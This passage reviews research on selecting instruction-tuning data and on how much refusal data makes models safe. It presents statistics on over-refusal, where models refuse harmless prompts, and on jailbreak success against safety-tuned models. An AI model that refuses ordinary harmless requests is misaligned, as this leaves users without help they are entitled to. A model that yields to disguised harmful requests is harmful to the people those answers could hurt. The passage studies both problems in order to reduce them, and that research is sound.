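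Papers do not always compute IFD the same way. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) writes it as a ratio of losses instead of perplexities, which can reverse the ranking. The example above scores 0.75 as a ratio of losses. An answer whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.50, so it ranks lower. As a ratio of perplexities, that answer scores 0.82 and ranks higher.

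The score also has weaknesses that Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) describe in *T-SHIRT*. Replacing "average" with "mean" in a request for the average of four numbers made the score drop sharply. If every token had a $\Delta_t$ of 0.01, the example would score 0.99, near the top of the ranking, although no part of the answer depended much on the request. A stock refusal might come close to this because most of its words are the same whatever the request. A tiny difference could then decide whether the filter ranks it near the top or discards it.

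Ratings are easier to understand: a model reads each example and grades it, as ChatGPT did for AlpaGasus. DEITA, another method, trains its own graders on ChatGPT's labels, then skips examples that are too similar to ones it has already chosen. SelectIT needs no outside model. It asks for a grade from 1 to $K$ and checks how much probability the model puts on each possible grade:

$$E = k^{*}\times\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|p_i-p_{k^{*}}\right|$$

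Here $p_i$ is the probability of grade $i$, and $k^{*}$ is the most probable grade. With five grades, a 4 that has 80% of the probability, with the rest spread evenly, scores 3.0. A 4 with only 40% scores 1.0, which is lower than the 2.25 for a 3 with 80%. SelectIT then averages the scores over several wordings of the grading prompt, with a penalty when the wordings disagree, and over several models.

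Gradient methods estimate which examples would help with a particular task, and need sample examples from that task. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. If one update on example $x$, with step size $\eta$, moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta,x)$, then the loss on a target example $z$ falls by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(\theta,z),\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\rangle$$

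The estimate is large when the two examples push the weights in similar directions. LESS, the best-known method of this kind, works in four steps:

1. It trains the model briefly on a small part of the pool and saves checkpoints.
2. It computes each pool example's gradient at each checkpoint, adjusts it for the training algorithm and compresses it by random projection.
3. It computes the average gradient for each group of target examples.
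4. It adds up the similarities across checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, and keeps the pool examples with the highest totals.

For a group $V$ of target examples and $N$ checkpoints, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(x,V)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_i\,\cos\left(\nabla\ell(V;\theta_i),\,\Gamma(x;\theta_i)\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the adjusted gradient. With several groups, an example keeps its best score.

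### When random samples did as well

Two studies in 2024 raised doubts about whether selection methods beat random sampling. In one, subtitled "Random Selection is Almost All You Need", Xia and colleagues tested six methods, including LESS, IFD and SelectIT, on two large pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and more than 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Most of the methods did not significantly beat random selection. They had done better in their original papers, where the pools were smaller but also came from fewer sources, so pool size may not explain the difference.

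In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested more than 60 combinations of selection method, dataset and subset size on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They drew three random samples for each baseline and corrected the AlpacaEval win rates for answer length. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, an IFD-based method was the best at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Part of this reversal may be noise, since any two sets of 10,000 from a pool of 15,000 share at least 5,000 examples.

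The choice of benchmark mattered as much. Random samples did worst on MMLU but were competitive on an average of seven similar tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which response follows the instruction, the full dataset beat both random and selected subsets.

Selection often failed to save money too. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples cost about \$16 in rented computing. Choosing a subset cost about \$13 with ChatGPT's ratings, \$34 with DEITA and \$111 with the IFD-based method, before any training on the chosen examples.

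The newest null result is in *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), which tested five measures of difficulty on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with subsets from 1% to 75% of the data. Random samples were competitive throughout and often the best. For most methods, including random selection, accuracy stopped rising by the time the subset held half the data, so almost any method would appear to match the full set beyond that point.

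### Coverage as an explanation

Pandia and colleagues' explanation is that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the pool, while a random sample represents all of it. To measure this, they grouped the examples into clusters by the model's internal representation of them. They then compared the share of each cluster in the full set ($P$) with its share in the subset ($Q$), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

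$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Random samples always had the lowest average divergence, and the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90.

Those correlations are inflated because they pool subsets of all sizes. A subset with 75% of the data naturally resembles the full set more than a 1% subset does, and it also gives the model more to learn from, so size alone would produce some of the correlation. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether the relationship is causal.

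In a second, more direct experiment, they chose one random example from each cluster, which guarantees coverage without regard to difficulty. On the multiple-choice sets, this did about as well as random sampling, as expected under the explanation for pools that a random sample already covers. On 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, which spans many subjects, it beat random sampling in 11 of 15 comparisons, mostly by less than 2 points, tied in one and lost in three. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster instead brought no improvement.

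High scores for individual examples do not guarantee a good set, because scoring can narrow the dataset. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) also shows this narrowing, in a comparison of sets of 5,000 examples chosen from a mixed pool. Random selection largely kept the original mix of sources, while two of the scoring methods, TADS and TSDS, took most of their examples from a few sources.

### When selection beat random samples

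Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, report one of the clearest positive results. For each example in the pool, their method finds the most similar other example, $C$, and shows it to the model as a demonstration. The score is the resulting change in loss:

$$\mathrm{MIWV}(x,y)=L(y\mid x,C)-L(y\mid x)$$

MIWV stands for Model Instruction Weakness Value. A high score means the demonstration did not help, which the researchers take as a weakness worth training on. Examples with no close match in the pool also tend to score high, so the method favours variety.

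A model trained on the top 1% of Alpaca as ranked by MIWV (520 examples) beat a model trained on the full set in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Its wins exceeded its losses by 12.7% of the comparisons. With Alpaca's usual settings, the small run would take about 12 updates and the full run about 1,219. In a separate test on an older model, random subsets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15% always did worse than full Alpaca. Less training alone therefore cannot explain the MIWV result, since the random subsets also had less training and did worse.

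In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), Han and Huang score each candidate example by using it as a demonstration and measuring how much it lowers the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of related examples, giving more weight to the less similar ones. Training on the top-scoring 10% beat training on the full set in all four pairwise comparisons and on 35 of 44 benchmark results. The main comparisons have no random baseline, so they don't show whether the gain came from good selection or just from training on fewer examples.

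Han and Huang include a random baseline only in their medical test, which used 30% of a set of medical questions and answers. The selected examples beat the random ones on all six results, in one case by 65.3% to 45.7%. But training on the full set gave 71.3% on that same test, and using a random 30% would not usually lower the score so much. Han and Huang give one score per condition, so an unlucky training run could account for part of the gap between selected and random examples.

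In the same paper, the top 10% of one pool by IFD and the top 10% by an unweighted version of the new measure shared only 10.1% of their examples, about the same as two random tenths would. Yet models trained on examples selected by IFD scored nearly as well in the pairwise comparisons as those trained on examples selected by the new method. Apparently a pool can contain many different subsets that work about equally well, and no particular score is needed to find them.

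T-SHIRT addresses IFD's two weaknesses. It counts only the tokens that depend most on the request, and it selects examples whose scores stay high and steady when random noise slightly alters the text's numerical representation. Fu and colleagues compared it with random selection and other methods, each choosing 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, which pairs Alpaca's requests with GPT-4's answers. The averages below for the "other seven" benchmarks exclude GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

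| Training set | Llama-3.1-8B: all eight | GSM8K | Other seven | Qwen-2.5-7B: all eight | GSM8K | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 42.2 | 32.8 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 77.1 | 49.0 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 30.7 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 33.1 | 52.1 |
| Longest 5% | 46.8 | 51.3 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 52.9 |
| IFD 5% | 46.9 | 51.6 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 86.5 | 52.6 |
| T-SHIRT 5% | 47.7 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 87.2 | 53.3 |

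T-SHIRT beats random selection by 4.7 points on one model and 7.8 on the other. Without GSM8K, the leads shrink to 2.1 and 1.2. Qwen's drop to 33% on GSM8K after training on the random sample looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected form than a loss of mathematical ability. Similarly, in the Greek study, the seed that scored 68.7 also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Choosing the longest answers, which requires no model, achieves most of T-SHIRT's gain.

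Searching for a combination of selection rules can also beat random sampling. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that this approach improved three small models' scores on reasoning tests by 1.8 to 3.7 points over training on the full pool. On the smallest model, the next best method was a random subset, which scored 0.9 points below the searched recipe and 0.9 points above the full pool.

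### Selecting for a known target

Selection has a clearer advantage when the developer can supply examples of what the model should learn. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use the symmetry of the gradient formula above. If training on a pool example lowers the loss on the target, training on the target should lower the loss on that pool example by about the same amount. So they train a model briefly on 1,024 target examples and find which pool examples' losses change most. This avoids computing a separate gradient for every example.

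One study selected up to 8,192 examples from pools of 36,864, drawing half of each selected set at random to keep it varied. It gave every model the same number of updates and tuned the learning rate for the random baseline, which put its own method at a disadvantage. Across ten runs with fresh samples, the method gave a lower loss on the target than random selection, and in some cases it helped as much as doubling the number of examples. The gain was small when the pool came from the same dataset as the target, because a random sample then already resembled the target.

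These results measure how well the model predicts the target's answers, not whether people prefer the model's own answers. The random baseline doesn't use the 1,024 target examples. A developer with that many could train on them directly, and the comparison doesn't show whether selection would add much beyond that.

Selecting examples for a known test does not always beat random sampling, either. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, chose 70,000 examples from a pool of 2 million by their similarity to the test questions. They averaged scores over five runs on a 16-billion-parameter model. An established similarity method, RDS+, scored 82.60, against 82.58 for a random sample and 83.25 for the full pool. Their own improved version scored 83.96. Choosing the longest examples, which had worked well on Alpaca-GPT-4,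 scored only 74.24, possibly because training cut off every example at 2,048 tokens, so the longest may have lost their endings.

RDS+ did better in the study that introduced it, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, where it beat a balanced random sample at every size. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it scored 50.8, against 50.9 for training on the full pool, and with over a million it did better than the full pool. But random selection beat all the other methods tested except one. When the compute budget included selection, RDS+ was worthwhile only at around 326,000 examples or more.

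The best way to select examples that match a target also depends on the candidate pool and the subset size. Among methods that used LESS's gradients, Nayak and colleagues found that taking the best matches for each target example in turn worked well for small subsets, while methods that try to match the whole distribution of target examples worked better for large ones. Neither pattern held consistently when they changed the candidate pool.

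### Why the studies disagree

Selection has more room to improve on a random sample when the pool is noisy, because random sampling keeps bad examples at the same rate as good ones. This fits Jiang and colleagues' large gains on the original Alpaca and the small differences in Shu and colleagues' study, where a random 3.5% scored less than a point below the full pool. Noise does not explain every result, though. Diddee and Ippolito also used Alpaca, with a model of the same size, and most methods still failed to beat random selection consistently.

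The judge may account for some of that difference. Diddee and Ippolito corrected for length. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 score pairs of answers in both orders, but their scoring rule doesn't correct for length. Their highest-scoring examples included stories and explanations, while the lowest were often simple edits to punctuation or words, so their method probably selected longer answers. Their gains on multiple-choice benchmarks are harder to attribute to length, but they are also smaller. The top 1% of Alpaca averaged 56.2, against 55.3 for the full set.

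The same method can beat the full dataset in one study and lose to it in another. IFD subsets did worse than full Alpaca at every size tested in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, but beat the full set every time in Han and Huang's. Han and Huang used a version that takes less compute because a small model calculates the scores. When Jiang and colleagues tested that version, it beat full Alpaca at three of four sizes. The studies also used different pools, tuned models and judges, so the version is probably not the whole explanation.

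Subset size affects how selection methods compare with random sampling. In a very small subset, good selection can help, but a few odd examples or an unlucky seed can also hurt results. In Pandia and colleagues' Tülu 3 test, selecting 1% of the data with two of the difficulty scores gave 7.5% and 11.5% on a reasoning benchmark, against 47.4% for random selection. With 5% of the data, the same two scores gave 49.7% and 47.2%. With very large subsets, all methods choose many of the same examples.

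The largest leads over random samples, in the medical test and on GSM8K, look less secure because they come from tables with one score per condition. Shu and colleagues averaged five runs and found a lead of 1.4 points. A good general-purpose method can realistically be expected to beat random selection by a point or two, and sometimes not at all. The gain can be larger when there is a clear target or the pool has many bad examples.

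### Safety in the pools and the tests

None of these studies tested for harmful answers or over-refusal. They measured mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, prediction of the target's answers, or a judge's preference. Several used TruthfulQA, their closest test to one of safety, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Fu and colleagues explicitly leave safety to future work.

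Filtering had also removed the relevant examples from some pools before selection began. The version of WildChat that Xia and colleagues used contains only non-toxic requests. Jiang and colleagues removed examples affected by "AI censure" from one of their two pools, which probably took out many refusals and disclaimers.

Random samples do well when they cover the behavior being trained, so the finding does not automatically apply to safety. Suppose a pool of 50,000 examples contains 50 refusals. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one refusal on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Even a crude keyword search would find more. A method for selecting the best safety examples should therefore be tested against a stricter baseline, the same number of safety examples chosen at random.

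## Adding measured amounts of safety data to a fixed generic set

A developer can also keep the generic data fixed and add safety examples in measured steps. This produces a dose curve, which shows how a model's behaviour changes with the number of safety examples added. Bianchi and colleagues produced an early and much-cited dose curve in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, and concluded that "adding just 3% safety examples" can make a model substantially safer.

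### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues started with a fixed set of 20,000 random examples from the cleaned Alpaca dataset. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of their harmful instructions, each paired with a safe response from GPT-3.5-turbo. Most of the responses were refusals, and both samples in the paper contain the phrase "as an AI language model". The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether a few examples with disclaimers can change a model, but it can't separate the effect of the disclaimers from that of the refusals.

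The researchers tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B for four epochs, using a method (LoRA) that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The three models gave similar results. The tests included:

- 100 malicious instructions and 100 mostly harmful questions;
- 178 requests for hateful text and 40 instructions on controversial subjects;
- paired instructions about physical safety, one of which asks the model to explain why shoving a potato into a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution;
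- 50 harmless XSTest prompts and 50 ordinary Alpaca requests.

The model without safety data gave 44 unsafe responses out of 50. Average harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed, as these scores for LLaMA 7B show. The first three tests measure reading comprehension, science knowledge and physical common sense, and the last column is the win rate on 300 AlpacaEval requests.

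| Safety examples added | Share of all examples | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0% |

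The differences in win rate could be due to chance. However, these tests would not reveal a model that had become too cautious, because few of their requests look dangerous. On XSTest, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of the 50 harmless prompts, which used phrases such as "kill time" and "kill weeds". When the researchers compared responses to these prompts blind, they often preferred the model with no safety data.

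### What the 3% means

No run used exactly 3%. If $s$ safety examples join 20,000 generic ones, their share is

$$\frac{s}{20{,}000+s}$$

which is 2.4% for 500 examples and 4.8% for 1,000. An exact 3% would take about 620. The headline is best read as a round figure near the bottom of the range that the researchers found sufficient.

The safety examples added very little training. With 500 of them in the mixture, a typical batch of 128 examples contained about three. Over four epochs, they added about 16 updates to a run of roughly 600.

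A percentage also implies that the proportion matters, which this experiment can't test because the generic set never changed size. The results don't show whether 500 safety examples would still be enough for a developer with 200,000 generic ones, or whether that developer would need 5,000. Bianchi and colleagues say they don't know whether the required number changes with model size.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates the finding more strongly, citing the experiment for the claim that about 5% refusals in the training data is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The main results in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* are average harmfulness scores, which can't be converted into a percentage of safe responses.

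### The missing generic control

Each run in the experiment adds either safety examples or nothing. No run adds 500 or 2,000 more Alpaca examples instead, so the experiment doesn't directly compare adding a few safety examples with adding the same number of generic ones, or with adding thousands of generic ones.

The model trained on 20,000 generic examples and no safety data still gave 44 unsafe responses out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 76% to 95%. Another 500 generic examples would have enlarged the set by 2.5%, and it is very unlikely that they would have made the model safe. The drop in harmfulness must therefore come almost entirely from the content of the added safety examples.

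Two later studies support this with far more generic data. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a model tuned on 300,000 generic examples, with refusals removed, answered 59.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tuned a small Brazilian Portuguese model on 291,223 generic examples, after which it refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. After further training on some 3,500 examples, 1,539 of them refusals, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests. The refusals came in a separate final training stage, which may have strengthened their effect. Even so, the low refusal rate before that stage was clearly not due to a shortage of generic examples.

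These results depend on the generic data containing few refusals. Bianchi and colleagues also inspected Guanaco, a model trained on conversations from the volunteer project Open Assistant, and found 24 of 50 responses unsafe instead of 44. They concluded that the conversations must include some safety data. Adding thousands of examples from such a source might well make a model safer, but only because some of them are unlabelled safety examples.

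GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safety responses, whereas another model had written most of the original Alpaca answers. Comparison with the unsafe model can't show how much this change of teacher contributed, particularly to the preference scores, but a control that added 500 ordinary answers from GPT-3.5-turbo could. The experiment also lacks harmfulness scores for LLaMA before any tuning, so generic tuning may have left the model as harmful as it was, or made it more harmful by teaching it to follow instructions.

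Menezes and colleagues came closest to running the missing comparison, but they varied the generic data instead of the safety data. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to sensitive requests fixed, and raised the generic share of the mixture from 10% to 60%, or from about 200 to 2,700 examples. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests when the generic share was 30% or less, and 14 or 15 of them when it was higher. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 11 of 34 at a 10% generic share to 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%.

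In this experiment, generic examples made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests and no more likely to refuse harmful ones. The researchers acknowledge that the numbers are too small to identify the best proportion of safety to generic examples, and they trained only one model at each proportion. Refusals of harmful requests were also near the maximum throughout, so generic examples had little room to increase them.

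### Later dose curves

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, measured the effect of safety data at finer intervals. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all of Alpaca, then trained it further on safety examples alone. For each amount of safety data, they counted unsafe answers to 2,000 harmful prompts and refusals of 500 harmless ones.

| Safety examples | Unsafe answers (of 2,000) | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
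|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 37 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 17 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 16 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 14 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 14 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The last 800 examples prevented only six more unsafe answers, so the curve is almost flat after 1,000. But the harmful test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, which makes this an easy test. The curve also starts at 600 examples, and most of the improvement may have happened before that. Because the number of epochs was fixed, three times as many examples also meant three times as many updates, so part of the early improvement could come from longer training.

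Over-refusal looks stable here at about 12%, but this also depends on the test. In a separate comparison with a higher learning rate, Li and colleagues trained the same model on 2,400 random examples from the same dataset, and it refused 56.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Training on all 19,000 examples raised this to 59.2%, while the rate of unsafe answers to one set of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to avoid refusal) fell only from 8.1% to 7.3%.

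More data made a bigger difference with another dataset, WildJailbreak. With 2,400 randomly chosen examples, the model answered 33.1% of the jailbreaks in a second test set unsafely. Using all 262,000 examples, about a hundred times as many, reduced that to 14.9%.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples and judged about 1,000 to be enough. Training on that many led to a much lower attack success rate than training on 100, with slightly more over-refusal and no loss of reasoning ability.

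How the examples were written mattered at least as much as their number. Training on 1,000 safety examples with reasoning taken directly from the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, lowered the average attack success rate from 63.3% to 38.0%. The same number of examples lowered it to 6.7% after the researchers rewrote the teacher's instructions so that it recognised the danger in its reasoning and refused without wavering.

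*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an even clearer case of more data not helping. A model of the same size answered 70.3% of harmful requests after training on 40,000 examples from the SafeChain dataset, and 71.3% after training on 1,000 of them.

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues used a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each example has a request, a safe answer that the model should prefer, and an unsafe answer that it should avoid. They applied it to four models whose developers had already given them some safety training. Their dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with 18 styles of jailbreak. Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 points, and three of the models made most of that progress within the first 2,000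 examples. The fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B, was still improving in roughly a straight line when the data ran out.

The Egida curve doesn't transfer easily to supervised fine-tuning. The models it measured could already refuse, and each training example included one of the model's own mistakes. Without those advantages, the same method, DPO, can fail completely. When Menezes and colleagues tried it on an earlier version of their model, the model learned to rate safe answers above unsafe ones almost perfectly during training, but refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it had to write the answers itself.

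*WildTeaming at Scale* gives the largest estimate of how much safety data a model needs, based on mixing increasing amounts into 150,000 generic examples. According to the paper, earlier work had used at most 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 generic ones. As in that work, the first 2,000 safety examples brought a significant improvement, but it took up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, whether plain or disguised.

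The gap between 1,000 and 60,000 examples comes mostly from what the researchers required the model to do. A thousand examples may be enough for a model to handle familiar kinds of harmful requests, but it needs far more to handle requests disguised in many different ways.

In *DataRx* (2026), a few safety examples greatly reduced the harm caused by tuning a model on school mathematics, but adding more from the same source sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The researchers suggest the model had overfitted to the few kinds of risk the examples covered.

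### Over-refusal and the harmless examples

Enlarging a safety set can reduce over-refusal. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, increasing a mixture of harmful and harmless requests from 500 examples to 3,000 cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 71.6% to 2.4% on a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 22% to 2.4% on an 8-billion-parameter model. The rate of answering harmful requests changed by only a few percentage points. The results in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* therefore don't show that 2,000 safety examples are always too many.

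The same researchers then kept the total at about 1,000 and changed how many of the requests were harmless.

| Harmless examples | 7B: harmful requests answered | 7B: harmless requests refused | 8B: harmful requests answered | 8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 84.4% | 1.6% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 78.0% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 11.2% | 51.6% | 3.7% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 4.8% | 14.0% |
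| 500 | 73.4% | 2.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |

Ten harmless examples, or 1% of the set, cut the larger model's over-refusal from 84.8% to 52.0%. An even split of harmless and harmful examples undid most of the safety training, given that the models had answered 82.2% and 83.5% of the harmful requests before that training. One likely reason is that the harmless examples contained long chains of reasoning and a full answer, while the harmful ones ended after a few sentences. The harmless half therefore supplied far more than half of the tokens.

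Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with 100 harmless examples. Adding them cut over-refusal from as much as 54.7% to 12% or less, but raised the attack success rate from 1.3%–2.0% to 4.0%–7.3%.

In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the model was still over-cautious with half of the XSTest prompts despite training on 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data had too few harmless requests that look harmful, and the later result fits that explanation. A hundred such requests may reduce over-refusal more than thousands of generic ones. The comparison favors the hundred, though, because Zhang and colleagues took them from XSTest and tested on another 150 prompts from the same collection. The two experiments also used very different models. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also supports matching harmless examples to the wording that sets off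 refusals, instead of using generic Alpaca data.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests on one subject can also make it refuse requests on other subjects, including harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests reduced its unsafe answers across a broader set of harmful requests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%. The wording of the refusals also matters, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the ranking of different wordings stayed the same from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

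Models also differ in how much safety data they can be trained on before they start to over-refuse. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained two of their models on as many as 100,000 examples. With 50,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in a large test of harmless requests and 70% in a harder version, while Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000.

### Saturation and unfamiliar attacks

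A flat dose curve means that more examples of the same kind no longer improve the score on a particular test. Suppose that harmful requests come in several styles, that style $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the test, and that the model answers a share $u_k$ of the requests in that style. The measured attack success rate is

$$U=\sum_k w_k u_k$$

If a style is missing from the test, its $w_k$ is zero, and the model can fail on it every time without changing $U$. But an attacker can choose the style with the highest $u_k$, so a rate of 0.70% on requests like those in the training data is almost no evidence about the worst case.

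Simply rephrasing the safety examples can change how well they work. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original harmful questions and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions or on an even mixture of the two. Without any safety training, the model gave safe responses when asked whether it agreed with a hateful statement, but wrote the hateful text when instructed to. The researchers did not test any of their models against deliberate attacks, and they expected expert attackers to succeed.

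*WildTeaming at Scale* shows how large the gap can be. The researchers added different kinds of safety data, about 50,000 examples of each, to 300,000 generic examples. The "disguised" requests are jailbreaks that the researchers generated from tactics seen in real conversations, and the hand-written jailbreaks come from a separate collection called "Do Anything Now".

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Hand-written jailbreaks answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
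|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The model trained on plain examples answered only 1.9% of plain requests but more than half of the disguised ones. Tens of thousands more plain examples probably wouldn't close that gap. Training on disguised requests didn't fully protect against plain ones either, since that model still answered a fifth of them.

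Tests of over-refusal have the same weakness. The model trained only on disguised harmful requests refused 54.8% of the disguised harmless ones but only 7.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, slightly less than the 8.4% refused by the model with no safety data.

Some protection extends to new attacks. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues excluded the subjects and jailbreak styles used in their test set from the training data, and attack success rates still fell, though by widely varying amounts across styles. Their test is stricter than one with prompts from the training source, but it uses ready-made templates, one of which comes from the same family as two of the training styles.

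Zhang and colleagues' tests included PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's answers. After training on 1,000 of the improved examples, their 7-billion-parameter model answered 4% of plain harmful requests and 12% of those that PAIR had rewritten. The test had only 50 requests, so the difference is four answers.

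## Small targeted sets against much larger ones in safety training

Some researchers have compared a small, deliberately chosen set directly with one many times its size, rather than adding safety data in steps. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* comes closest to testing curated against generic data. Its chosen examples are harmless requests, added to keep a model from refusing too much after it had learned to refuse harmful ones.

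### 248 harmless requests against 22,000

A refusal trigger is harmless wording that a model learns to associate with refusing because it appears in a harmful training request. One such request asks for help creating a testimonial video with actors posing as genuine users. A model that learns to refuse this request may also learn to refuse others that contain "create a video" or even "Can you help me".

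To collect these triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and rewrite the request without the harm. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one "legally and securely". They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it.

An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, altered to refuse less, refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before training on refusals alone and all of them afterward. The safety-trained models refused requests less often the more loosely GPT-4o paraphrased them.

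The training loss has one part for each kind of data:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{i}\ell(x_h^i,y_r^i;\theta)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell(x_b^j,y_a^j;\theta)$$

The first sum covers harmful requests $x_h$ paired with refusals $y_r$, and the second covers harmless requests $x_b$ paired with helpful answers $y_a$. Here $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sums. With $\alpha=1$, the model trains only on refusals.

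The researchers kept the harmful data fixed and changed the harmless data, using about 22,000 Alpaca examples for one model and 248 examples made from the triggers for the other. The table gives the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Koala (general requests) | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
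| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.00% | 96.00% | 56.00% |
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 0.00% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.80% | 99.10% | 5.40% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.00% | 0.00% | 3.00% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0.00% | 2.12% |

The 248 examples prevented far more over-refusal than the 22,000 did, but led to somewhat more harmful answers. The paper's table shows that the model still refused more on all five harmless tests than it had before safety training, which contradicts the text's description of refusals as falling below their original level.

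The paper's summary column is also misleading. It is labeled as an average but is the sum of the mean refusal rate and the mean attack success rate. The untrained model, which answers almost everything, therefore scores about the same (89.95) as the Alpaca-trained model, which refuses almost everything (90.04). The trigger-trained model scores 32.90.

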